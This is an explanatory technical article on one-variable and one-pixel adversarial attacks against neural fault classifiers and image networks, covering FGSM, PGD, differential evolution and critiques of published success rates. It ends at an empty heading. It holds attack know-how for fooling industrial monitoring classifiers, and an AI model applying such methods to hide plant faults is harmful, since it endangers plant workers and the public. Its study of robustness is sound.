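# Single-variable adversarial attacks on industrial neural networks and defences against them

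## Neural networks in industrial monitoring and how they are fooled

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples with known answers. Factories generate many such examples because their instruments continuously log temperatures, pressures and flows, and engineers use the trained networks to monitor equipment. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a network's input that makes its output wrong. A single-variable attack changes only one of the input numbers. In the one-pixel attack on images, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced in 2017, that number belongs to a pixel. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) describes an attack that changes a process measurement.

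Most of the industrial research on such attacks concerns fault classifiers, which take a plant's measurements and output the name of a fault, or "normal operation" when nothing is wrong. Factories also use neural networks for other tasks. Anomaly detectors raise an alarm when measurements depart from their usual pattern, without identifying the cause. Visual inspection networks use camera images to classify products as sound or defective. Soft sensors estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly, such as a product's purity between laboratory tests. Prognostic models predict how long a machine part will last.

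### From sensor readings to a fault label

A network monitoring a reactor may receive temperatures around 120 °C, pressures in the thousands and valve positions in per cent, so engineers first bring all the variables to a common scale. Zhuo and colleagues mapped each variable to the range from 0 to 1. If temperatures in the data range from 118 to 123 °C, a reading of 120.5 °C becomes 0.5. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) instead subtracted each variable's mean and divided by its standard deviation in their benchmark of attacks on plant data, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. With a mean of 120 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the same reading becomes 1.0.

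The choice of scaling matters because researchers state the size of an attack in scaled units. In this example, a shift of 0.1 is 0.5 degrees under the first scheme and 0.05 degrees under the second.

The input may cover one moment or a stretch of time. In the one-variable study, a Tennessee Eastman sample is a list of 52 scaled values. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used a sliding window of 32 time steps, so each of their samples holds 32 values for each of the 52 variables, or 1,664 in total. They tried three networks on these windows: a multilayer perceptron, which treats the window as one long list; a network of gated recurrent units, which processes it in time order; and a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along it.

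Inside the network the values pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function named softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and that the classifier assigns the label with the largest one. For example, a classifier with three classes (normal operation, fault A and fault B) might produce scores of 4, 3 and 1. The probabilities are then about 71%, 26% and 4%, and the label is "normal". If a small change to the input lowers the first score to 3.4 and raises the second to 3.6, the probabilities become about 43%, 53% and 4%, and the label changes to "fault A". The scores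 change smoothly with the input, but the label changes abruptly at certain places in the input space, called decision boundaries. An attacker's task is to move a sample across one of these boundaries.

### Two public datasets

Plants seldom publish their fault records, so researchers often use two public datasets. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a control problem. Its 52 variables are control signals and measurements of flows, liquid levels, pressures, temperatures, compressor power and the chemical composition of several streams. The dataset has 28 fault types and one normal condition. Zhuo and colleagues used the first 21 faults and normal operation, with about 500 samples of each. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used a far larger version, with 100 simulated runs of 2,000 time steps for each of the 28 faults.

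The other dataset comes from steelmaking. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Steel Plates Faults* (2010) lists 1,941 instances with 27 features and seven defect types: pastry, Z-scratch, K-scratch, stains, dirtiness, bumps and a remainder class of other faults. R Documentation's *steelplates* shows that the features include the defect's coordinates, area in pixels, perimeters and brightness, which image software extracts from a picture of the plate and which are therefore not direct sensor readings like a temperature. The features also include the plate's thickness and two yes-or-no columns for the type of steel. Several features are calculated from others; for instance, the dataset includes both the area and its logarithm.

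Zhuo and colleagues held back 30% of the samples for testing, and their deep network labelled 75.8% of those correctly on Tennessee Eastman and 78.4% on Steel Plates. They also trained two older kinds of model. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which copies the majority label of the most similar training samples, reached 57.4% and 68.6%. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, reached 56.2% and 69.1%. Random guessing among 22 equally common classes would give under 5%, so all of these models had learned something, but even the best was wrong on roughly one sample in four before any attack. The three networks of Pozdnyakov and colleagues scored between 88.7% and 90.7%, but they had more data and a window of time to work with, so the gap is weak evidence that the networks themselves were better.

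### The vocabulary of attacks

The March 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on machine learning by when they take place. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training, so the finished network is faulty from the start. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters the samples fed to a network that passes ordinary tests. Single-variable attacks are a form of evasion.

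The altered sample is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a model that was right about the original gets the new version wrong. Researchers had demonstrated such examples against spam filters by 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image networks have the same weakness and coined the term.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label chosen by the attacker. The difference matters in a plant because changing "cooling water fault" to "normal operation" hides the fault, whereas changing it to another fault still sets off an alarm, though operators may then look in the wrong place. An untargeted success rate counts both outcomes equally.

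Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters; NIST's definition also includes the training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, either only the label or all the probabilities, but has little or no other information. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Security researchers study white-box attacks even where they are unrealistic, because such attacks approximate the worst an operator could face.

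Restricting attackers to black-box access offers limited protection. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a substitute network on inputs and outputs collected from their fault classifiers, then used it to compute adversarial changes to the inputs. These changes degraded the original classifiers' performance about as much as several white-box attacks did.

### How large is a change?

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original sample, because anyone can change a network's output by replacing the whole sample. Researchers measure closeness with norms, functions that reduce a list of changes to a single number. For example, if an attack on a sample with three variables adds 0.3 to the first, leaves the second alone and subtracts 0.4 from the third, the change is (0.3, 0, −0.4), and each of the four usual norms gives it a different size.

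| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, 0, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | the number of variables that changed | 2 |
| l1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| l2 | straight-line (Euclidean) distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l-infinity | the largest absolute change | 0.4 |

The l1, l2 and l-infinity norms are given by ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p = 1, p = 2 and the limit p → ∞. The l0 count is also called a norm, although it isn't strictly one, because doubling every change leaves it the same. The attacker's perturbation budget is a limit on one or more of these sizes. A one-variable attack has an l0 budget of 1, and usually a second limit on how far that variable may move.

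Carlini and Wagner regard these norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though none is perfect. That justification does not apply to plant data, because nobody judges by eye whether one set of 52 numbers resembles another. A small norm on a process sample shows that the change is small in scaled units, but not whether an operator or an alarm would notice it.

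### Two attacks that change every variable

Researchers compare single-variable attacks with standard attacks, which spread their changes over the whole input. The standard attacks use the loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how poorly the output of a network with parameters θ on input x fits the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to x, written ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to change each input variable to raise the loss and how fast the loss rises.

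Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every variable by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the gradient on three variables is (0.2, −5, 0.01) and ε is 0.1, the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The sizes of the entries can be ignored because an l-infinity limit lets each variable change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker gains nothing by moving any of them less. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

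Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because networks behave in a largely linear way, so the effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the FGSM step changes no input by more than ε but shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs. If the input is a window of 1,664 numbers and ε is 0.05 standard deviations, the output shifts as much as it would if a single input of average weight moved by 83 standard deviations.

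By that reasoning, an attack on one variable would be hopeless if the weights were all alike, but they differ in the three-variable example. To a first approximation, the step raises the loss by 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.521, and the second variable alone accounts for 0.5 of it. Single-variable attacks depend on this kind of unevenness or on moving the one variable a long way.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the FGSM step in smaller portions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test of a network's resistance in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

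xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The attacker starts at the original sample or at a random point within the budget around it, computes the gradient there and takes a step of size α. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. Under an l-infinity limit, projection clips each variable to the allowed range. For example, with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04 from the original sample, a variable that moves the same way three times would end up 0.12 from its original value, so projection sets the difference back to 0.10. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process. Because the loss surface is curved, the best direction may change along the way, and PGD can correct for this but FGSM cannot. Each PGD step requires one gradient computation.

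Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from experiments on two image datasets under an l-infinity limit, and it does not rule out isolated weak spots that gradient-based attacks miss.

Both methods work on plant data. Pozdnyakov and colleagues varied ε from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the accuracy of all three of their networks fell significantly even when ε was below 0.05.

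### Counting successes

Zhuo and colleagues attacked only those test samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, since there is no point in fooling a model that is already wrong. Their success rate is the share of those samples that end up with a wrong label. Robust accuracy has a different denominator: it is the share of all test samples that the model still labels correctly under attack. When the attacks cover every correctly labelled sample, one figure follows from the other:

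robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

If an attack flipped half of the deep network's correct predictions on Tennessee Eastman, where its clean accuracy is 75.8%, the success rate would be 50% and the robust accuracy 37.9%. A reader who mistook the success rate for robust accuracy would think the model much more robust than it is. Success rates can also be based on few samples. On Steel Plates, 30% of the 1,941 samples is about 580, of which the deep network labelled about 460 correctly, so a success rate there is based on at most about 460 samples.

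Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its chosen label. For clean data, Zhuo and colleagues averaged it over the samples the model labelled correctly, and their deep network had a mean confidence of 81.7% on Tennessee Eastman. For attacks, they averaged the probability of the wrong label over the successful cases. The higher this average, the less an operator can rely on low confidence to detect attacks. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

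## What changing one variable means

Under the l0 budget of a one-variable attack, only one entry in the list of changes may differ from zero. Zhuo and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for a change η such that

f(x + η) ≠ f(x), with ‖η‖₀ = 1 and ‖η‖₁ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to sample x. The number ε limits how far the variable may move, and it lies between 0 and 1 because the data are scaled to that range. The l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of a vector with one non-zero entry all equal the absolute value of that entry, so Zhuo and colleagues could have used any of them for this second limit with the same result.

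*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits how many pixels the attack may change but not the size of the change, so the chosen pixel can take any colour. The paper writes the limit on the number of pixels as ‖e(x)‖₀ < d with d = 1, which taken literally would rule out any change. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) gives the limit as "at most 1", which is how the attack works in practice. The attacks of Su and colleagues needed large changes, averaging between 123 and 158 per channel on a colour scale from 0 to 255, depending on the network.

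### Lines instead of a ball

A sample with n variables is a point in a space with n dimensions. Changing one variable moves the point along a line parallel to one of the axes, so the attacker has n lines to search, which all cross at the original sample. Su and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary image of three pixels, where a one-pixel attack searches three perpendicular lines and a two-pixel attack searches three planes. A Tennessee Eastman sample has 52 lines, and each ends where its variable reaches 0 or 1. If ε is 0.1, the attacker can search only the part of each line within 0.1 of the sample.

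Attacks that change every variable search a solid region around the sample, either a ball (under an l2 limit) or a cube (under an l-infinity limit). The 52 lines searched by single-variable attacks have no volume, but they can extend far beyond that region. Robustness to one kind of attack therefore does not imply robustness to the other. A classifier might give the same label along all 52 lines but a different label at a point just beside them. Conversely, a proof that changes of up to 0.05 per variable never alter the label does not show that the label stays the same when one variable changes by 0.5.

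The search grows quickly as more variables are allowed to change. There are 52 ways to choose one variable out of 52, 1,326 ways to choose two and 22,100 ways to choose three. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) points out that finding the smallest number of variables that will change a label is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An attacker limited to one variable avoids this difficulty and can search the variables one by one.

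However, the shape of the search space causes problems for gradient methods. Raising either the first or the second variable by 0.2 is permitted, but the point halfway between those two changes raises both variables by 0.1 and breaks the one-variable limit. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that PGD measures robustness accurately under l2 and l-infinity limits but not under l0 limits. They attribute this to the broken-up shape of the permitted region.

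### A linear example

A small linear classifier shows what the restriction costs an attacker. Suppose it computes a score f(x) = w·x + b from three variables, with weights w = (4, 1, 0.5), and outputs "normal" when the score is positive. A certain sample has a score of 0.4, which is its margin m. A change r = (r₁, r₂, r₃) alters the score by

w·r = 4r₁ + r₂ + 0.5r₃

and the attacker must bring this sum to −0.4 to reach the decision boundary. To cross it, the change has to be slightly larger; Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, add 2% for this purpose.

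If only variable i changes, the score changes by |wᵢ| times the size of that change, so the attacker needs a change of m/|wᵢ|. This is 0.1 for the first variable, 0.4 for the second and 0.8 for the third. The variable with the largest weight needs the smallest change, m / max|wᵢ| = 0.4/4 = 0.1.

If all three variables can change and we measure the change r by its l2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, with equality when r is parallel to w. The smallest successful change therefore has size m/‖w‖₂. In this example, ‖w‖₂ = √(16 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 4.15, so the size is about 0.096. The change is about (−0.093, −0.023, −0.012), which is still mostly in the first variable.

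Finally, suppose the attacker may move every variable by up to δ. The score falls most when each variable moves the full δ in the direction that lowers the score, and the total fall is then δ(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) = δ‖w‖₁. The smallest sufficient δ is therefore m/‖w‖₁ = 0.4/5.5 ≈ 0.073.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive a general rule that includes these cases: the smallest change, measured in the lp norm, is the margin divided by the lq norm of the weights, where q = p/(p − 1). For an l1 limit, q = ∞ and the lq norm is the largest absolute weight, so the answer is the same as for the one-variable attack. An attacker who can change the inputs of a linear classifier by a total of 0.1 can therefore do no better than changing a single input by the full 0.1. With more than two labels, the attacker repeats the calculation for every rival label, using the differences in scores and weights between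 that label and the current one, and takes the smallest result.

### When one variable costs little extra

An attack limited to a single variable must change that variable by more than if it could change them all, and how much more depends on how unequal the weights are. The table gives the smallest change that uses up a margin of 0.4 for three sets of weights.

| Weights | One variable | All variables, l2 size | All variables, change to each |
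|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| one of 4 and fifty-one of 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| fifty-two of 1 | 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.0077 |

In the first row, where one weight dominates the rest, the single variable has to move only about 4% further than the smallest l2 change. In the last row, it has to move √52 ≈ 7.2 times as far as the smallest l2 change, and 52 times as far as each variable moves when all of them move together. These are the largest possible ratios for 52 inputs, and they occur when the weights are all alike.

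The comparison depends on how the size of a change is measured. In the middle row, the single variable moves 0.1 and the 52 variables move 0.014 each, so an attack restricted to one variable must move it much further. But the 52 changes (0.0136 each before rounding) have a combined l2 size of 0.098, almost the same as the single change. In the first row, the three equal changes have a combined l2 size of 0.126, more than the 0.1 required when only one variable changes. Zhuo and colleagues compared their attack with FGSM and PGD at equal l2 size. This favours the one-variable attack over FGSM, which at an l2 size of 0.1 can move each of 52 variables by only 0.014.

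The formulas also assume that the variable can change by the required amount without leaving its permitted range. Suppose the first variable in the example is 0.06 on a scale that starts at 0. It can fall by at most 0.06, which lowers the score by only 0.24 and doesn't change the label. The method of Modas and colleagues would then also lower the second variable by 0.16. An attacker limited to one variable would have to lower the second by 0.4 instead. Modas and colleagues measured the effect of the permitted range on sparse attacks on photographs. A version of DeepFool that ignored the range fooled a network on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the altered pixels to the range from 0 to 255, the rate fell to 13%.

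A neural network is not linear, so its gradient at the sample can stand in for the weights only when the change is small. Modas and colleagues rely on decision boundaries being nearly flat close to a sample, and they recompute the boundary repeatedly because it is not flat farther away. A one-variable attack without a tight ε may move the variable across its whole range. Over that distance the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide, and the outcome depends on which decision regions the sample passes through.

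### Pixels, sensors and time windows

So far a variable has meant one number in the input, but researchers do not always count that way. Su and colleagues treat a pixel as one number in their formula, but their attack describes each change with five: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. A one-pixel attack on a colour image can therefore alter three input variables. For a 32-by-32 image with 256 levels per channel, the attacker can choose from about 17 billion altered images, compared with fewer than 800,000 if only one channel may change.

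Croce and colleagues regard limits on pixels and limits on channels as separate settings whose results are not directly comparable, and their results support this. They attacked a network trained against l1-limited adversarial examples. The network misclassified 81.0% of the test images when the attack could change 24 pixels, but 38.3% when it could change 24 channels. Results for one pixel are therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing one process variable, even apart from the differences between photographs and industrial plants.

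Time windows raise a similar problem. Each sample used by Pozdnyakov and colleagues holds 32 successive values of each variable, so "one variable" could mean one reading (one number) or one sensor (32 numbers). If the window advances one step at a time, a single altered reading appears in 32 consecutive windows, moving from the newest position to the oldest. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks (FDIA) on Power Dynamical Systems* (2024) counts a window as attacked if any time step in it contains an alteration. This definition suits a detector, but it doesn't distinguish one altered reading from a long run of them.

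An attacker who controls all 32 values of a sensor can make any change that an attacker who controls one value can, and many others. An attacker who can only add a constant offset to the sensor cannot change one value alone. If a network responds to the difference between two successive readings, adding 0.1 to both leaves the difference unchanged, while adding 0.1 to only one shifts it by 0.1. Each sample used by Zhuo and colleagues covers a single moment, so in their study changing one reading is the same as changing one sensor.

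The variable that an attacker changes may be a control signal rather than a sensor reading. *Learning the Non-linearity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which uses Tennessee Eastman as a test case, lists 41 of the 52 variables as process variables and the other 11 as manipulated variables, which the control system adjusts. An attack on one of those 11 alters the classifier's copy of a control signal without requiring a false reading from any instrument in the plant.

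### Variables that depend on each other

Steel Plates fits the idea of a single-variable change least well, because many of its features come from the same picture of a defect. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the defect's lowest and highest horizontal coordinates as separate features. If an attacker raises only the lowest coordinate far enough, the defect's left edge lies to the right of its right edge. The logarithm of the defect's area is also a separate feature. If the area rises from 100 to 1,000 pixels, its base-10 logarithm has to rise from 2 to 3, but a one-variable attack cannot change both.

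Other features can take only certain values. According to R Documentation, the coordinates and the area are whole numbers. The type of steel is recorded in two yes-or-no columns. Changing one of them from 0 to 0.1 describes a plate that cannot exist, and changing it from 0 to 1 describes a plate made of both types at once, unless the attacker also changes the other column. The two limits that Zhuo and colleagues state cover only the number and size of changes, so they don't rule out these impossible inputs.

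Zhuo and colleagues chose Steel Plates partly because they consider visual sensors easier to attack. But an attacker who altered the camera's picture would usually change several features together, since a larger outline changes the coordinates, the perimeters, the area and everything that the image software calculates from them. A change to a single feature is most plausible in the table of numbers that the software passes to the classifier. Success rates on Steel Plates measure how sensitive the classifier is to each number it receives, not how easily someone could fool the whole inspection system. Process variables in a running plant also constrain one another, because physical laws link them.

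### The trouble with distortion

Zhuo and colleagues report many of their results by distortion, which they define as ε divided by the original value of the attacked variable. The measure is easy to read as a percentage error, but the same shift gives a much larger distortion when the original value is near zero. For a shift of 0.1, the distortion is 20% if the original value is 0.5, 200% if it is 0.05, and undefined if it is 0. They note that a variable at 0.2 can reach a distortion of 400%, because it can rise by 0.8 before reaching the top of the range.

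A fixed percentage limit on distortion also restricts some variables more than others. At 10%, an attacker can change a variable at 0.9 by 0.09 but a variable at 0.02 by only 0.002, so the attacker can barely change any variable near the bottom of its range.

When data are scaled from 0 to 1, a distortion of 10% changes a reading by 10% of its distance from the lowest value in the data, not by 10% of the physical reading. For a reactor at 120.5 °C whose temperature never fell below 118 °C in the data, that is 0.25 °C. If the data include a start-up at 100 °C, the same distortion is 2.05 °C. Distortion is of no use on data scaled by mean and standard deviation, because an average reading has the value 0 and any percentage of 0 is 0.

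The absolute shift ε avoids these problems, and Zhuo and colleagues use it to compare the vulnerability of individual variables. It is still a fraction of the range in the data, so a reader needs that range to convert it into degrees or bars. Su and colleagues also report an "average distortion", but theirs is the plain change in colour levels, so the two studies' distortion figures measure different things.

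### Few-variable attacks, patches and faulty sensors

Several other attacks change only a small part of the input. Yuan and colleagues report that one attack, which uses a saliency map (a ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output), succeeded on 97% of samples by modifying about 4% of the input features. Changing even a few more variables can make an attack much more successful. When Su and colleagues allowed three pixels instead of one, the share of attacked images that one network mislabelled rose from 68.7% to 86.5%. Both figures may include images that the network already mislabelled before the attack, so the increase is more informative than either figure alone.

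Comparing attacks by the number of variables they change can also be misleading when the inputs differ in length. One pixel is 0.1% of a 32-by-32 image, while one variable is 1.9% of a Tennessee Eastman sample and 3.7% of a Steel Plates sample. A one-variable attack on Steel Plates changes about the same share of the input as the saliency-map attack.

An adversarial patch is a compact block of pixels, often a square, that the attacker can fill with anything. For untargeted attacks, Croce and colleagues used patches of 20 by 20 pixels, or 1,200 colour values. Patches differ from few-pixel attacks because the altered pixels must be neighbours. A sensor that an attacker controls throughout a time window is more like a patch than a pixel in that the altered values form one unbroken row.

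A broken sensor can produce exactly the same input as a one-variable attack. But a thermometer's drift does not depend on the classifier's decision boundaries, whereas an attacker chooses the variable and its value to cross one. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) likewise states that the aggressive and strategic nature of attacks creates new problems for fault detectors. A classifier that withstands every one-variable change up to a certain size also withstands every single-sensor fault up to that size, but good results on randomly chosen faults do not guarantee resistance to attack.

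Su and colleagues measured how much choosing the change matters for images by comparing their optimised attack with one that tried 100 random colours at random positions in each image. On the VGG16 network, the optimised attack succeeded on 63.5% of images and the random one on 15.6%. On another network the gap was much smaller, 68.7% against 49.7%. Because the random attack had 100 tries at each image, a single random fault would cause a misclassification less often than the random attack did.

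## The one-pixel attack and searching without gradients

An attacker who may change only a few inputs has to decide which ones. Papernot and colleagues chose them using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of a network's outputs changes with each input. From it they built a saliency map, which shows how much changing each input by the same fixed amount would help the attack. If brightening pixel A by one unit adds 0.03 to the probability of the label the attacker wants, and brightening pixel B adds 0.001, A ranks far above B. Computing the Jacobian requires white-box access. Su and colleagues point out that people may notice the changes this method makes.

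Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attacked networks using only their outputs, without gradients. They mentioned that changing a single pixel can change the label, but used this as the starting point for a greedy search that altered more pixels. According to Su and colleagues, the pair never measured how often one pixel was enough. The greedy search fooled two networks on about 98% of images, altering 30 of an image's 1,024 pixels on one network and 33 on the other.

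Su and colleagues studied attacks that change only one pixel. They searched for them using differential evolution, a method Storn and Price published in 1997. It combines candidate solutions from a population to make new ones and keeps whichever work better.

### Evolving a pixel

Each candidate in the one-pixel attack consists of five numbers that give a pixel's position and new colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates, drawing their coordinates uniformly from the whole image and their colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of the colour values fall outside the permitted range of 0 to 255 and need correcting.

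The attacker inserts each candidate pixel into the image, submits the image to the network and uses the resulting probabilities to calculate the candidate's fitness. Su and colleagues ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and used the probability of the desired label as the fitness. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, they ran an untargeted attack that tried to minimise the probability of the true label.

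In each generation, the attack combines existing candidates to make 400 children. Each child competes with the parent in the same place in the population and replaces it only if the child is fitter. A very good candidate therefore can't take over the population at once, and the search keeps exploring different parts of the image. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the probability of the desired label exceeds 50% on CIFAR-10 or that of the true label falls below 5% on ImageNet.

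The initial population costs 400 queries to the network and each generation another 400, so a full run takes

400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 queries

The average run was shorter than a full run, at between 12,400 and 20,000 queries for the three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 for the ImageNet network. Even a full run tries only about one in 425,000 of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a 32-by-32 image.

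The attack needs no knowledge of the network's parameters, but it needs its output probabilities. If the network returned only a label, every candidate that failed to change the label would have the same fitness, and selection could not favour those that came closer to changing it.

Gradients are a poor guide to changes this large, and there is no gradient with respect to a pixel's position. Differential evolution only compares fitness values, so it also works on models that have no usable gradients. Su and colleagues plotted the fitness over the generations and found that it sometimes fell smoothly and sometimes dropped abruptly between generations.

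### A misprint in the update formula

Su and colleagues print the following rule for making a child:

xᵢ(g+1) = x_r1(g) + F · (x_r2(g) + x_r3(g))

Here g is the generation, r1, r2 and r3 are three different candidates picked at random, and F is 0.5. Standard differential evolution subtracts x_r3 from x_r2 instead of adding it. *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule with a minus sign. The sign makes a large difference, as an example with three invented candidates shows.

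| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate r1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Candidate r2 | 14 | 12 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| Candidate r3 | 8 | 16 | 220 | 60 | 30 |
| Child, using the difference | 13 | 18 | 180 | 60 | 90 |
| Child, using the sum | 21 | 34 | 400 | 120 | 120 |

The child made with the sum lies in row 34 of an image with only 32 rows, and its red value is far above 255. This is typical because the starting coordinates average 16.5, so children made with the sum would have coordinates averaging 16.5 + 0.5 × 33 = 33, and more than half would fall outside the image along each axis.

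The sum would also prevent the search from converging. Once the candidates have clustered around a promising pixel, any two of them differ only slightly, so the standard rule takes small steps and refines the solution. With the sum, candidates clustered around column 12 would produce children around column 24.

The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. It appears again in a follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), but its text describes adding the scaled difference between two candidates. Anyone who programs the attack from the printed formula will get a different and much worse search.

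### Success rates on two versions of CIFAR-10

The best-known results are Su and colleagues' untargeted success rates of 68.71% for an all-convolutional network, 72.85% for Network in Network and 63.53% for VGG16. They used the version of CIFAR-10 from the competition website Kaggle, whose images have been altered and are noisier than the originals. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every other class, and counted the image as fooled if any of them succeeded, so an image could receive up to 363,600 queries. They report testing 500 images per network, but none of the three rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 500, so their description of the counting must be incomplete.

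On the original CIFAR-10 test images, the rates for the same three designs were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. The two experiments differed in several ways.

One difference was the choice of images. On the original set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly. The Kaggle sample also included images that the network had labelled wrongly, and the network's own prediction seems to have stood in for the true label. Such images are often easy to push to another label, but they can explain only part of the gap. The all-convolutional network had a reported accuracy of 86.94%. If that held for the attacked images, the network mislabelled about 13% of them before any attack. Even if the attack succeeded on all of those, it must also have succeeded on about 64% of the correctly labelled ones to reach 68.71% overall, nearly three times the rate on the original set.

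Su and colleagues point to image quality. The original images contain less noise, so the networks classify them more accurately and with more confidence, and an attack must shift the output further to change the classification. The researchers also made small changes to two of the networks.

They also made the search smaller to save time on the targeted attacks, cutting the population to 300 and the number of generations to 50, which allows 15,300 queries. They justified this by saying that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded early. Yet the average attack on those images took 16,000 queries for the all-convolutional network and 20,000 for VGG16, so the smaller search may have missed some successful attacks.

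Inferring untargeted success from nine targeted attacks explains little. Su and colleagues compared this method with direct untargeted attacks on the original images. The two success rates were 22.67% and 22.60% for the all-convolutional network, and they differed by about one and three percentage points for the other two networks.

Later tests on correctly labelled images support the lower figures for most networks. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 samples. Zhao and colleagues attacked 1,000, running the original method ten times on each image and counting the attack as successful if any run succeeded.

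| Test on CIFAR-10 | Network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, Kaggle images | All-convolutional | 68.71% |
| | Network in Network | 72.85% |
| | VGG16 | 63.53% |
| Su and colleagues, original images | All-convolutional | 22.60% |
| | Network in Network | 35.20% |
| | VGG16 | 31.40% |
| Vargas and Su | ResNet | 33% |
| | LeNet | 59% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ten runs | ResNet18 | 27.2% |
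| | Network in Network | 32.0% |
| | VGG16 | 58.4% |

The results for Network in Network agree closely despite the difference in search effort, but those for VGG16 differ, possibly because of the extra runs or differences in training. Changing one pixel is enough to make most of the networks misclassify roughly a quarter to a third of these small photographs, and the weakest misclassify more than half. Su and colleagues write that one pixel is enough for most natural images, but the table captioned with that claim gives their rates as 35.20% and 31.40%.

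Targeted attacks, which try to reach one particular label, succeed far less often. They worked in 3.56% to 6.00% of cases on the original images, and Zhao and colleagues found 5.0% to 13.2% with an improved search. The label an attacker can reach also depends on the class of the image. An attack can change the label from cat to dog fairly easily, but hardly ever from cat to car. The untargeted rates therefore overstate how often an attack of this kind could disguise a plant fault as normal operation.

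Surveys still repeat a success rate of 70.97% from an early version of the one-pixel attack paper. A later version gave 68.36%, the average of the three Kaggle results, and reported that the attack fooled AlexNet on 41.22% of 600 ImageNet validation images. The final version gives an ImageNet rate of 16.04%, from 150 test images. AlexNet mislabelled 42.74% of ImageNet images without any attack, so a success rate of about 41% would mean little unless the sample excluded those images.

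The comparison with random search is also hard to interpret. Su and colleagues say that the random attack had 100 tries per image but also that both attacks used 80,000 evaluations, which matches neither 100 tries nor a 40,400-query run. If the random attack had only 100 tries, its success on about half the images for the all-convolutional network means that vulnerable pixels were common there and an attacker hardly needed an elaborate search.

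### How one pixel affects a whole network

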